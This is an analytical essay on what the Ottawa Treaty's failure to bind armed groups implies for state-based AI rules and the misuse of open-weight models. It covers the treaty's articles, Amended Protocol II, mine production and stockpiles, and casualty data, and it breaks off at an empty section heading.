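# What the Ottawa Treaty's gap on armed groups shows about AI rules and the misuse of open-weight models

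## The argument and the terms it depends on

The Ottawa Treaty is a 1997 agreement between states that bans antipersonnel mines, which are explosives that fighters bury or hide so that a passing person will set them off. It entered into force in 1999, and most of the world's countries belong to it. Only states can join, and armed groups that answer to no government have continued to lay mines. Some people see that gap as a warning for artificial intelligence (AI). Many proposals for controlling AI rely on treaties between governments, or on licences and duties for the companies that build AI models. Some of those companies publish their models for anyone to download, including criminals and terrorists. The argument is that such rules would do as little about the misuse of a downloaded model as the treaty did about an armed group's mines. This argument has some force, but how much depends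 on what several of its terms mean.

### Mines, States Parties and armed groups

The treaty's text, which the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS) publishes as *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to explode at "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and to injure or kill. The *Frequently asked questions* on the treaty from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that the ban covers a device rigged to a tripwire but not the same device fired by a soldier using remote control. Mines meant for vehicles are also outside the ban. Because the definition depends on how a device is triggered and not on who made it, it also covers homemade devices. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, uses the term "improvised landmines" for improvised explosive devices that meet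 the treaty's definition, and these are the mines armed groups mostly rely on.

A State Party, meaning a state that has joined the treaty, promises never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer antipersonnel mines, apart from a small number for clearance training. It must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten, though it can ask for more time to clear the land. The treaty had 162 members in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Five states' withdrawals, the first in the treaty's history, had taken effect earlier that year, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the demining charity Mines Advisory Group. The United States, Russia and China never signed.

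A non-state armed group is an organised armed force that is not part of any state's forces. The militias fighting Myanmar's military government are one example. "Non-state actor" is a much wider term for any person or body that is not a state, including armed groups, ransomware gangs, lone poisoners and software companies.

### Published weights and company servers

The AI models discussed here consist largely of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that encode what the model learned (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Weights are stored as data, so anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model.

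The developer of a closed model keeps the file. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) to servers run by the developer or a licensed host. According to Stout, the API's owner can see account creation, payment signals, the use of proxies to hide a location, and the pattern of queries. If the company dislikes what it sees, it can refuse a request or close the account.

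*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained weights are available for others to download, run and adapt. It distinguishes this from both fully open-source software and remote access through an API. According to the paper, the distinction matters for regulation because people can use the model "without ongoing dependence on a centralized provider". When someone runs the model at home, the developer has no log to read and no account to close. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and if the developer takes them down, other people still have their copies.

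The published models can still be capable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts that in early 2025 the American company OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models, OpenAI's closed and DeepSeek's open-weight. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published the weights of Kimi K3. Stout reports that even sceptical observers rated it about level with the best publicly available models from the start of the year.

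### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the inference runs as follows.

1. The Ottawa Treaty binds only states.
2. Armed groups, which cannot join it, went on using mines after it took effect.
3. Private actors can copy an open-weight model and run it without the help of any state or developer.
4. Therefore a state-directed AI regime (a treaty, licensing system or law that works by binding states, or developers under their jurisdiction) would leave private actors' misuse of open-weight models untouched.

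The premises are roughly accurate. ABC News reports new mine use by armed groups in twelve countries, and Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, lists ten of those twelve as States Parties. So armed groups were laying mines even in countries whose governments had accepted the ban.

However, the argument still needs a premise to connect its two premises about mines to its one about models. The missing premise is something like "a rule for states cannot change what people do with a thing they can obtain without a state's help." Adding it makes the mines evidence for a general principle rather than just a similar case, and the dispute is then about whether that principle is true.

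The best version of the argument adds that models fit this rule better than mines do. Each improvised mine takes explosives, a trigger and somebody willing to assemble them, while copying a released model takes only a download. If governments could not keep mines from armed groups even though every mine had to be made or obtained, it is hard to see how they would do better with a file. A gap in the regime would also matter more. One uncovered developer, meaning a developer able to build and release a capable model but outside the regime's reach, could supply every private actor in the world with a single release. Gomes thinks restrictions in any one jurisdiction are unlikely to contain the spread of something so easy to copy. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, supports making the hosts of open-weight models liable for harm but predicts that the most sophisticated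 attackers would move to platforms beyond American reach. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that "there is no practical way to prevent the spread" of software that turns ordinary drones into autonomous weapons.

The two halves of the argument appear in separate sources. The ICRC lists as a misconception the view that the Ottawa Treaty is ineffective because armed groups disregard it. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* makes a similar argument about AI, but its precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It opposes the writer Sebastian Mallaby's proposal for an AI counterpart to that treaty, an idea that the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* also raises. The article points out that the treaty began with five recognised nuclear powers and that four more countries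 have since acquired the bomb. It also uses Mallaby's own concession against the proposal, quoting his point that once someone has an open-weight model, nobody can stop them using it.

The nuclear record is odd evidence for a worry about private misuse, since all four newcomers were states. Mines are a better comparison, because those who kept laying them include armed groups, which could not join the treaty. But writers who bring the Ottawa Treaty into debates about AI may be making a different point. Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, describes how campaigners and middle-sized powers secured a ban despite the great powers' resistance, and applies that lesson in diplomacy to autonomous weapons without discussing armed groups.

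### Three claims that the argument runs together

"The treaty doesn't stop armed groups" can mean at least three things, which differ a great deal in how much they assert:

- **The legal claim:** the treaty does not bind the groups.
- **The conduct claim:** the groups' behaviour did not change because of it.
- **The impossibility claim:** nothing anyone does to states could change the groups' behaviour.

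For example, a law against selling alcohol to children binds the shopkeeper and not the child. That doesn't mean children drink as much as they would without the law, much less that no rule for shopkeepers could affect how much they drink.

The legal claim is correct in the sense that a group cannot become a party, although the ICRC adds that the prohibitions apply to groups indirectly, through the States Parties that have jurisdiction over them. The conduct claim needs much more evidence than continued use. A group that still lays mines may lay fewer of them, lay less effective ones, or start later than it otherwise would have, and other groups may have given them up. Testing the claim requires comparing what groups do under the treaty with what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe. For the same reason, a fall in mine use after 1999 would not by itself show that the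 treaty caused it.

The impossibility claim is the hardest to support, because a single treaty's failure leaves every other measure open. Russell fully accepts the premise about copying, saying that no one can contain the code, but still rejects the conclusion. Russell proposes that states agree on measures against proliferation and that all makers of civilian drones check who their customers are, limit where the drones can fly and build in a switch to disable them. The aim is to keep private actors from assembling swarms large enough to kill thousands, though Russell concedes that there is no obvious way to stop small numbers of homemade weapons. The proposal may or may not work, and it depends on drones being physical objects that somebody has to manufacture. But it is coherent to believe, as Russell does, that the software can't be controlled and that governments should still act to limit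 the harm.

The argument's conclusion about AI requires something close to the impossibility claim, but its premises about mines establish only the legal claim and give some support to the conduct claim. Most of the disagreement about the comparison seems to come from people switching between these three claims without noticing.

### What "untouched" means

A regime leaves misuse untouched if the amount, timing and severity of misuse are the same as they would have been without the regime. For example, if misuse doubles in the year after a law takes effect but would have tripled without the law, the law has affected it.

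Amount covers the number of incidents and the number of people able to cause them. Severity is the harm each incident does, so a regime that left attackers with a less capable model might reduce it even if they attacked just as often. Timing is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose a model that can find serious software flaws becomes available to criminals nine months later than it otherwise would have. They still get the same tool, but defenders have had nine months to fix the flaws. If defenders used that time, some attacks that would have succeeded will fail. Otherwise, the delay makes little difference.

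On this definition the conclusion is a very strong claim, and refuting it achieves little because one small effect anywhere would be enough. A regime that delayed misuse by a week would have touched misuse, but might still not be worth adopting. Someone who finds the argument persuasive would probably settle for the weaker conclusion that the effect would be too small to matter. That position is more reasonable and harder to dismiss, but it depends on the size of the effect, and the fact that armed groups still use mines is very little evidence of that size.

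### Two kinds of state-directed regime

"State-directed" also covers two different projects. One limits what states themselves do, as a treaty against autonomous weapons in national armies would. The agreements that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses are also mainly of this kind. The paper assumes that the major AI projects of the future will involve states and treats well-resourced governments as the likely violators, though it adds that many of its mechanisms could also serve domestic regulation. A treaty that limits states may do nothing about a fraudster's downloaded model, but that is not its purpose.

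The other kind makes states supervise private developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of models developed with more than a set amount of computing power, including audits of the models and of the developer's information security and governance. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) goes further and proposes an international body to monitor development and enforce bans on large-scale training. Any effect these measures have on private misuse comes through what developers build and release.

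Some plans combine the two. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter one another by threatening sabotage, which works on their intentions. Because terrorists and other rogue actors are less predictable, it adds a separate programme to limit their capabilities by controlling AI chips, guarding unpublished weights and building safeguards into models.

How much the Ottawa Treaty's record can show depends on what kind of agreement it is. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022), a Washington think tank, distinguishes bans from nonproliferation regimes. In its scheme, a ban such as the one on mines forbids making or stockpiling the weapon but leaves the underlying technology accessible, while a nonproliferation regime tries to block access to the technology itself. If that is right, the persistence of homemade mines is weak evidence about a regime that tries to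 keep dangerous weights from being published. The distinction is a little too neat, since the Ottawa Treaty also forbids States Parties to transfer mines to anyone and requires them to act against people under their jurisdiction who break the ban.

Most of the leading AI developers are companies, so they are "non-state actors" too. Rules that work through states can still reach them, because a government can find a developer more easily than an anonymous user. For example, on July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot's K3 came out, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of having built it by harvesting the outputs of a model belonging to the American developer Anthropic. Within hours, Stout recounts, the US Treasury secretary was talking of sanctions and of the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom American firms may not freely export. Such a listing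 can deprive Moonshot of suppliers and might make it hesitate over its next release. But as Stout also points out, it does not prevent anyone in the United States from downloading K3.

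## How the treaty's law reaches armed groups it does not bind

An armed group cannot join the Ottawa Treaty, but several of the duties the treaty places on governments concern mines that other people make, carry and lay. A State Party has to deal with those mines whether or not those people accept the ban.

### What the articles require

Article 1, in the text that UNMAS publishes, forbids a State Party ever to transfer antipersonnel mines "to anyone, directly or indirectly", or to assist, encourage or induce "anyone" to do what the treaty forbids States Parties to do. "Anyone" includes a rebel army, so a State Party breaks the treaty if it ships mines to a friendly militia across the border or sends instructors to help the militia lay mines it already has. Maslen and Herby (1998), who both belonged to the ICRC's delegation at the final negotiations in Oslo, add in *An international ban on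 anti-personnel mines* that Article 1 covers granting someone a licence to manufacture mines. A government that captures a rebel stockpile can't keep it for its own use, because the article also forbids acquiring and retaining mines. These rules remove States Parties as a lawful source of supply but do little about a group that makes its own mines.

The negotiators intended the definition in Article 2 to cover homemade mines. According to Maslen and Herby, a number of states wanted to ensure that the ban covered improvised explosive devices, and after an Australian initiative the delegates in Oslo accepted that anything improvised or adapted to work as an antipersonnel mine counts as one. National laws can be broader. Zimbabwe's *Anti-Personnel Mines (Prohibition) Act* refers to devices "designed, altered or intended" for placing in or near the ground, which would seem to include a rewired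 artillery shell.

Once a homemade device counts as an antipersonnel mine, the affected state has to report the mined area as far as it can, fence it off and clear it, and it can ask other States Parties for help. Dresner (2024) observes in *From the Middle East to West Africa* that work against improvised explosive devices tends to be military and security work, and argues that improvised mines also call for humanitarian mine action under the treaty. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists at least 25 States Parties with known or suspected contamination from improvised mines.

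Article 5 requires each State Party to clear every mined area under its jurisdiction or control, no matter who laid the mines. Azerbaijan, which has not joined the treaty, objected to this in a 2023 statement, saying that the state that laid the mines should be responsible for clearing them (reproduced by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2025). The objection is understandable, but a similar rule for armed groups would often leave nobody to do the work, since a group may have no money or deminers, or may no longer exist, by the time the fighting ends. Article 5 can therefore reduce the harm from a group's mines without changing the group's behaviour.

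A government's duty to clear mines extends to land that rebels hold. Maslen and Herby expected other members to sympathise with a government that could not reach its minefields, and the treaty lets such a government ask to extend its deadline by up to ten years at a time. Clearing that land may have to wait until the front line moves or the war ends.

Article 9 requires governments to impose a duty on the people who lay mines, whom the treaty itself does not bind. Each State Party must take "all appropriate" measures, including criminal penalties, to prevent and suppress prohibited activity "undertaken by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control". The Chemical Weapons Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540 also require states to control private conduct through national law.

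### A rebel lays a mine

Suppose a rebel in a State Party to the Ottawa Treaty buries a homemade bomb with a pressure plate on a path that soldiers and villagers both use. Anyone who steps on the bomb will set it off, so it is an antipersonnel mine under Article 2. The rebel has not broken the treaty, because he has no duties under it. The rebel's act alone does not put the government in breach either, but the government would be in breach if it had helped him or failed to take appropriate measures against such acts.

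A rebel who lays a mine has probably broken the law of the country. If the legislature has implemented the treaty with a statute that bans mines, laying one is a crime even if it hurts nobody. Without such a statute, prosecutors have to rely on general offences such as murder or the illegal possession of explosives. In an armed conflict, the rebel may also have broken the international rules on mine warfare that bind armed groups directly.

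The courts of the country where the rebel laid the mine can hear the case. In a drafting guide, the ICRC advises that implementing laws also cover any other territory the state controls and the acts of its nationals abroad. If the rebel is a citizen of a neighbouring State Party with such a law, that country can prosecute too. Other countries have no duty under the treaty to try the rebel, even if the rebel later moves there, though their courts might be able to do so under the general law on war crimes.

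Now suppose the rebels control the whole valley. The government still has legal authority there. As Casey-Maslen (2010) explains in a note for the UN's library of international law, "jurisdiction" typically covers all of a state's sovereign territory, while "control" can extend to foreign land the state occupies. The statute therefore still applies in the valley, but the government has no police there to recover the pressure plate, the witnesses live under the group's rule, and the suspect is across the front line. The word "appropriate" in Article 9 probably excuses the government from making arrests it has no means to make. If so, the group can go on laying mines for years without anyone breaching the Ottawa Treaty.

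The threat of trial might not deter much even where a trial is possible, because someone who has taken up arms against the state already risks a long prison sentence or death. The statute's main advantage is that it may outlast the war. If the government retakes the valley, or police find the rebel in the capital years later, a prosecutor can still bring the charge, unless a time limit or an amnesty prevents it.

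### How many States Parties have the laws

The ICRC counts 165 States Parties, 46 of which have yet to report sufficient legislation. On 31 March 2025, a committee of the States Parties wrote to 43 of the treaty's then 164 members with outstanding commitments under Article 9, according to its observations on the treaty's official website (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025). By either count, about 120 members have apparently satisfied the requirement.

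The number with a dedicated mine law is probably lower. Maslen and Herby note that Article 9 normally, but not always, requires new legislation, and some states may consider their existing criminal law adequate. The totals also give every member equal weight, so Canada's implementing Act counts as much as one in a country where rebels are laying mines. Nor do the totals show how often mine-layers are prosecuted, since a law can go unused for decades and a state without a mine law can still convict a mine-layer of murder.

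### Rules that bind armed groups directly

The year before they negotiated the Ottawa Treaty, governments had written a mine treaty that binds rebels. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) is an annex to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an older agreement on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It provides that in an internal armed conflict on a member's territory, "each party to the conflict shall be bound" by its rules, even if an armed group has not signed it. The usual legal explanation is that a state's consent binds everyone on its territory, much as its ordinary laws do. The Protocol does not apply to riots or isolated acts of violence. Under its terms, applying it to a group does not change the group's legal status, which matters to governments that do not want to recognise rebels.

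So a treaty between states can place duties on people who cannot join it. The Ottawa Treaty places none on armed groups because of how its drafters wrote it.

The Protocol is less strict than the Ottawa Treaty, however. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* says the Protocol's rules "regulate, but do not ban" landmines. A group may lay antipersonnel mines if common detectors can find them, which under the technical annex means the mines give a signal at least as strong as eight grams of iron would. The mines must also stop working by themselves. No more than 10 percent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. A group can use longer-lasting mines only inside a marked and fenced area that its personnel watch, and must normally clear them before leaving. A short-term exception covers certain directional devices. In every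 case the group must not target civilians or lay mines indiscriminately. It must also record where its mines are and deal with them after the fighting.

The Protocol also bars its members from transferring any mine to a recipient other than a state or an authorised state agency. This covers anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa Treaty does not ban.

The rebel's bomb on the path has no timer, fence or sentry, so it fails these tests almost entirely. A homemade device may not count as a "mine" under the Protocol, since Maslen and Herby say only that some had suggested it does. If it doesn't, it would probably count as a booby-trap, and the rules against indiscriminate use cover those too. So for the crude mines that most armed groups lay, restricting them is closer to banning them than it looks.

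The difference between a ban and a set of restrictions matters more when somebody tries to enforce the rules. Laying the mine is itself the offence under a ban, while under restrictions an investigator may also have to establish whether there was a fence, who was watching it and what the target was. Restrictions are also hard to comply with. *Anti-personnel mines* (Droege and Brehm, 2025) cites a 1996 study for the ICRC that reviewed 26 conflicts and was endorsed by military officers from 19 countries. The study found that even professional armies had great difficulty following the rules on marking and mapping in battle, and rarely did so. There is little reason to expect guerrillas to do better.

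Customary humanitarian law also applies to armed groups, because it develops from the general practice of states and does not depend on joining a treaty. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) reports that the ICRC's study of this law identified at least 140 rules governing armed groups' conduct. One of these rules requires anyone using landmines to take particular care to minimise their indiscriminate effects, in both internal and international conflicts (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012, *Landmines (Rules 81–83)*). The ICRC (2020) also states that armed groups, like states, must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.

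These rules apply in places the Ottawa Treaty does not cover, such as Myanmar, which has not joined it. But "particular care" is a much looser standard than a ban. Droege and Brehm mention a stronger view that antipersonnel mines are indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal. That view would prohibit armed groups' mines everywhere, but it does not seem to be settled law, since the customary rule on taking care implies that states without a total ban may still use them.

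The Protocol binds rebels directly, but like the Ottawa Treaty, it relies on its member states to punish people who break it, including those who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians. It would give prosecutors another charge to bring against a rebel, but wouldn't make the rebel easier to arrest.

### What the negotiators left out in 1997

Some governments tried to make the Ottawa Treaty apply to everyone in a war. Austria's first draft had an article applying the treaty "in all circumstances, including armed conflict and times of peace". After a meeting in Vienna in February 1997, Austria removed the article as superfluous, because States Parties were already promising "never under any circumstances" to use mines. According to Maslen and Herby, this left the treaty with no specific reference to all parties to a conflict. This omission disappointed the International Campaign to Ban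 Landmines and several countries, above all Colombia, whose government was fighting guerrillas at the time.

Colombia submitted a paper on the matter in Oslo on 3 September 1997, but it did not succeed, and the delegates never voted on it. Velin (1997) reports in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that the conference received at least 57 amendments and settled all of them without a vote. The chairman and his helpers judged where the majority lay. In its closing speech, Colombia said that the parties to an internal conflict should try to bring the treaty's obligations into force through special agreements, which would not affect their legal status. Peru also insisted that the treaty must apply in internal conflicts.

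When Colombia signed the treaty that December, it declared its understanding that the ban applied to all warring parties with duties under humanitarian law. No other state contested this. The lack of objection only weakly supports Colombia's reading, since the other governments had just adopted a text without the words Colombia wanted. Opposition to those words may have been partly political. Both Colombia's speech and *Amended Protocol II* explicitly deny that obligations give rebels any new status, which suggests that governments were worried about appearing to recognize them.

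Two proposals on prosecution also failed. They might have made more practical difference, although neither would have led to arrests inside the valley. The first Austrian draft would have required States Parties to assert universal jurisdiction over wilful acts in armed conflict that caused death or serious injury, wherever those acts took place. A rebel commander whose mine had killed someone would then have risked trial if he travelled abroad. The second draft replaced this with the general duty that became Article 9. In Oslo, Switzerland then proposed compulsory jurisdiction over any national of a State Party who had used mines or ordered their use. Maslen and Herby regret the decision and suggest that it may have come from the negotiators' background, which was largely in disarmament.

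### Testing the ICRC's view

The ICRC's view that the treaty applies indirectly to armed groups seems right as a statement of law. Maslen and Herby say much the same of insurgents, but add "at least in theory". In practice, the state must have joined the treaty, its law must make mine use a crime, and its police and courts must be able to reach the offender. Myanmar has not joined, but most of the other countries where armed groups have recently laid mines have. Police and courts often cannot reach offenders where it matters most, because armed groups tend to operate where the government is weak.

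Under the treaty's procedure for checking compliance, States Parties can send up to nine experts to investigate a suspected violation, but the mission concerns a government's compliance, not an armed group's, and reports to a meeting of governments. Velin quotes a senior diplomat who complained that the system did not go far enough to establish who was using mines. Bongard and Somer argue more broadly that armed groups have obligations under humanitarian treaties but in practice fall outside the treaties' monitoring. Their organisation, Geneva Call, asks groups for voluntary pledges instead.

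Indirect application therefore has very little effect on a fighter in rebel territory while the war lasts. It has more effect on the people that fighter depends on. Article 9 requires states to suppress assistance with mine use, which includes knowingly selling detonators to a bomb-maker, and the police can reach a merchant who does this in a government-held town. They would still have to prove that the merchant knew what the detonators were for, which is difficult because quarries buy them too.

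## What happened to armed groups' mines after the treaty

An armed group can get a factory-made mine from a sympathetic government, capture one from an enemy's stores, or buy a stolen one. The mine was usually made by a state or its supplier, and it probably spent time in an army's stockpile. The Ottawa Treaty requires its members to stop producing mines and destroy their stockpiles, so in principle it could have kept these mines from armed groups without binding the groups themselves, but this would have disarmed them only if they had no other source.

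### Factories, stockpiles and trade

More than 50 states have produced antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped, according to Landmine Monitor. Four of those that stopped (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States) never joined the treaty. In late 2025 Landmine Monitor still listed 12 producers, all outside the treaty. Four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be producing or developing mines now. The other eight (Armenia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Vietnam) have no known current production but have yet to promise not to resume it. Singapore's only known manufacturer said in 2015 that it had left the business.

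The treaty's members have also destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Ukraine holds nearly all of the 3.6 million still awaiting destruction, and Greece holds the rest. Both countries missed their deadlines more than fifteen years ago.

The stockpile that matters to an armed group is the one in the country where it fights. Armed groups recently used mines in ten States Parties. Of those countries, Landmine Monitor lists only Mali, with 900 mines, and Togo, with 436, as keeping any for training. If the governments' declarations are accurate, a group that overruns a barracks in Colombia or Burkina Faso will find no antipersonnel mines there, but it may find artillery shells that it can make into mines.

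Stockpiles outside the treaty seem to have shrunk too, but the figures are less reliable. Landmine Monitor put them at about 160 million mines in 1999 and now estimates that they may be below 50 million. Much of that fall may reflect revised estimates rather than fewer mines. An earlier estimate gave China 110 million mines, but in 2014 China reported having fewer than five million, a difference nearly as large as the whole decline. It is also unclear how China counted its mines, and it may have counted a canister that scatters many mines as one mine.

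The open trade in mines had nearly ended before the treaty existed. The United States stopped exporting them in October 1992, and Landmine Monitor dates a de facto worldwide ban to the mid-1990s. From 1999, when it began publishing, Landmine Monitor did not conclusively document any transfer between states until November 2024, when the United States announced that it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. That record is impressive, given that several of the main exporters never joined the treaty, but it is weaker evidence about supplies to rebels, which governments tend to send in secret.

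### Factory-made mines that still got through

During the Cold War, governments supplied mines to insurgents they supported, in Afghanistan and Angola among other places. At least one government, Iran, seems to have continued after 1997, the year it says it stopped exporting mines. Between 2002 and 2004, demining organisations in Afghanistan told Landmine Monitor that they were clearing many hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000. The mines came from abandoned positions of the Northern Alliance, the coalition that had been fighting the Taliban. Israel also found Iranian mines in a shipment it seized off Gaza in January 2002. In August 2025, the Iranian defence ministry's export centre was still advertising two types of antipersonnel mine.

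In Myanmar, armed groups capture mines from the army. The campaign group Mine Free Myanmar reviewed press reports and photographs from January 2022 to September 2025 and found more than 60 such captures, in eight of the country's states and regions. The groups took hundreds of mines of four types. Because the survey was not exhaustive, Landmine Monitor believes the groups now hold a "very large quantity". Myanmar's army makes its own mines and has used them every year since at least 1999, so its opponents can expect to find more.

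Iran and Myanmar are both outside the treaty. These two cases fit the view that the treaty cut off armed groups' supply of mines from states that joined, but not from states that stayed out. On that view, armed groups' remaining access to factory-made mines depends more on which states stayed out than on the groups' inability to join. Two cases can't show, however, that armed groups never get mines from States Parties.

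### Why groups make their own

The explosive in an improvised mine can come from old shells, blasting supplies meant for quarries, or farm chemicals, so closing munitions factories affects very little of the supply.

In recent years armed groups have made such mines in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen, according to Landmine Monitor. Some are sophisticated; the armed wing of Hamas, for example, makes a mine that jumps about a metre into the air before it explodes. In Ukraine, Landmine Monitor found social media posts from a private organisation raising money to make 10,000 antipersonnel mines with 3D printers, for drones to drop. These volunteers are not an armed group and were helping their own country's army, but their appeal shows that making mines now takes little industrial equipment.

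Some armed groups may have switched to homemade mines because the treaty cut off the supply of factory-made ones, but several of the cases that Landmine Monitor describes have other explanations.

In Burkina Faso, fighters began using mines with pressure plates in 2018 because new measures blocked the signals they had been using to set off bombs remotely. The supply of factory-made mines had nothing to do with the change. The measures pushed the groups from a weapon that the Ottawa Treaty allows towards one that it bans and that is probably worse for civilians, because nobody is watching to see who steps on it.

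India never joined the treaty, and its army has an estimated four to five million antipersonnel mines. Even so, the Maoist insurgents there use improvised mines, presumably because building mines is easier than stealing them from the army. Landmine Monitor has attributed civilian casualties to these mines every year since 2009.

Other groups are too young to have switched from factory-made mines to improvised ones. Jama'a Nusrat ul-Islam wa al-Muslimin (JNIM), the al-Qaeda affiliate that reportedly lays improvised mines in Benin, Burkina Faso, Mali and Togo, formed only in 2017, two decades after the trade in factory-made mines closed. The treaty may still have affected what JNIM could obtain.

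Governments have also tried to control bomb ingredients. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, but smugglers kept bringing it in from Pakistan, where it was still legal. Such a ban may raise the price of a bomb, or force its maker to use something weaker, without greatly reducing the number of bombs. These materials are generally hard to control because farmers and quarries need far more of them than bomb-makers do. For West Africa, Landmine Monitor relies on "Out of Control", a Small Arms Survey study of trafficking in bomb components and commercial explosives.

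Improvised mines killed or injured 2,126 people worldwide in 2020 and 2,077 in 2024. If ingredient controls had sharply reduced the supply everywhere, the number should have fallen further. But the controls could also have prevented a large increase, so these figures don't show whether they were worthwhile.

### In how many countries armed groups use mines

Armed groups used mines in "about six countries per year", according to an Arms Control Association factsheet from 2022 or later. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) counts at least 13 countries in 2024 and the first half of 2025. ABC News lists twelve countries from the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor: India, Pakistan and ten States Parties (Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali, Niger, Nigeria and Togo). Adding Myanmar, where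 militias as well as the army lay mines, brings the total to 13, the same countries as the year before.

The number of countries where armed groups used mines seems to have doubled and then levelled off, but the doubling depends on counting the Sahel (the belt of Africa south of the Sahara) and the countries around it. Landmine Monitor's 2025 edition identified new use in Colombia, India, Myanmar and Pakistan. It dealt separately with nine African countries, where it warned that it is hard to document use and to confirm that the victim set off the device. It called the use in Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo only "possible". Without the nine African countries, the total is four, lower than the earlier figure of six.

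Governments have also started to report mines they previously left out. Cameroon told the other States Parties in January 2025 that it had a problem with victim-triggered explosive devices, although armed groups' devices had been causing casualties there since 2014. Burkina Faso first listed improvised mines in its report for 2023. Some of the apparent spread of these mines may therefore reflect better reporting, though the war in the Sahel has also expanded.

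The label "armed group" also covers mercenaries who fight for a government, which is a different problem from a rebel movement that no state controls. Both of the 2025 incidents that Landmine Monitor cites for the Central African Republic are attributed to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company that fought on the government's side.

A count of countries also doesn't measure how much mine use there is in each. For Cameroon, Landmine Monitor cites one death. Colombia's government database recorded 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024, 13 percent more than in 2023, and attributed 708 of them to dissidents from the former guerrilla army FARC. It had recorded another 788 by the end of July 2025. In Pakistan, a local partner of the campaign against landmines attributed five incidents to antipersonnel mines in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 43 in 2024. These national series are better evidence of a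 trend than the number of countries, because each comes from one source using roughly the same method from year to year. Both are rising, though Colombia is a State Party and Pakistan is outside the treaty.

### What the casualty figures measure

Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to MAG, which cites the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor. That is 10 percent more than the 6,279 recorded for 2024 and the highest total since 2020. This figure is poor evidence that the treaty is failing or that armed groups ignore it.

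The total of 6,279 casualties in 2024 covers far more than armed groups' mines. Landmine Monitor attributed 2,077 to improvised mines, 1,540 to factory-made antipersonnel mines, 1,431 to explosive remnants such as unexploded shells, 157 to anti-vehicle mines and 58 to leftover cluster munitions. For the remaining 1,016, it was unclear from the records what type of mine was involved or, in some cases, whether the device was a mine at all.

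The totals also count people in the year they were hurt, not the year somebody laid the mine, which affects how to read the 2025 figures. Syria's casualties rose from 1,015 to 1,602, about nine-tenths of the global increase of 650. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of the 2026 edition, described Syria to ABC News as "a post-war crisis" in which people are going home to land that is still mined. Over the same period, casualties in Myanmar, where the fighting continues, fell from 2,029 to 1,891.

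Casualty recording is also uneven. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar. That count was low because the only figures then available came from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and by November the total was two and a half times as high. For Nigeria, the preliminary count was 296, which was probably too low, while the government reported 577. The government's number was too high as a count of mine casualties, because it matched a UN dataset in which a third of the incidents were airstrikes or artillery fire.

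The breakdown by device is more useful than the total. The table gives Landmine Monitor's figures.

| Year | All casualties | Improvised mines | Factory-made antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,093 | 2,126 | 439 |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 1,741 | 414 |
| 2022 | 4,709 | 1,517 | 628 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 2,071 | 833 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 2,077 | 1,540 |

Improvised mines caused more casualties than any other device in 2024, as they have for nearly a decade. But their toll hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, while the toll from factory-made mines more than tripled. Armies are probably responsible for most of that increase. A summary of Mizzima Business Weekly's *Myanmar Records World's Highest Landmine Casualties as Conflict Intensifies, Says Landmine Monitor* (2026) attributes two-thirds of Myanmar's casualties in 2024 to antipersonnel mines, which would be about 1,350 people. If "antipersonnel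 mines" here refers to factory-made mines, Myanmar alone accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the world's casualties from them. Armed groups had captured some of those mines and laid them again, so this figure doesn't show how many casualties the army and its opponents each caused.

The column for improvised mines does not measure what armed groups did in a given year either. It includes devices left over from earlier wars. It also includes every improvised device that a victim set off, even those that only a vehicle could trigger, because investigators can rarely tell the difference after an explosion. Still, it is the closest thing in these figures to a measure of harm from armed groups' mines, and it is roughly flat.

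### States that stayed out and states that left

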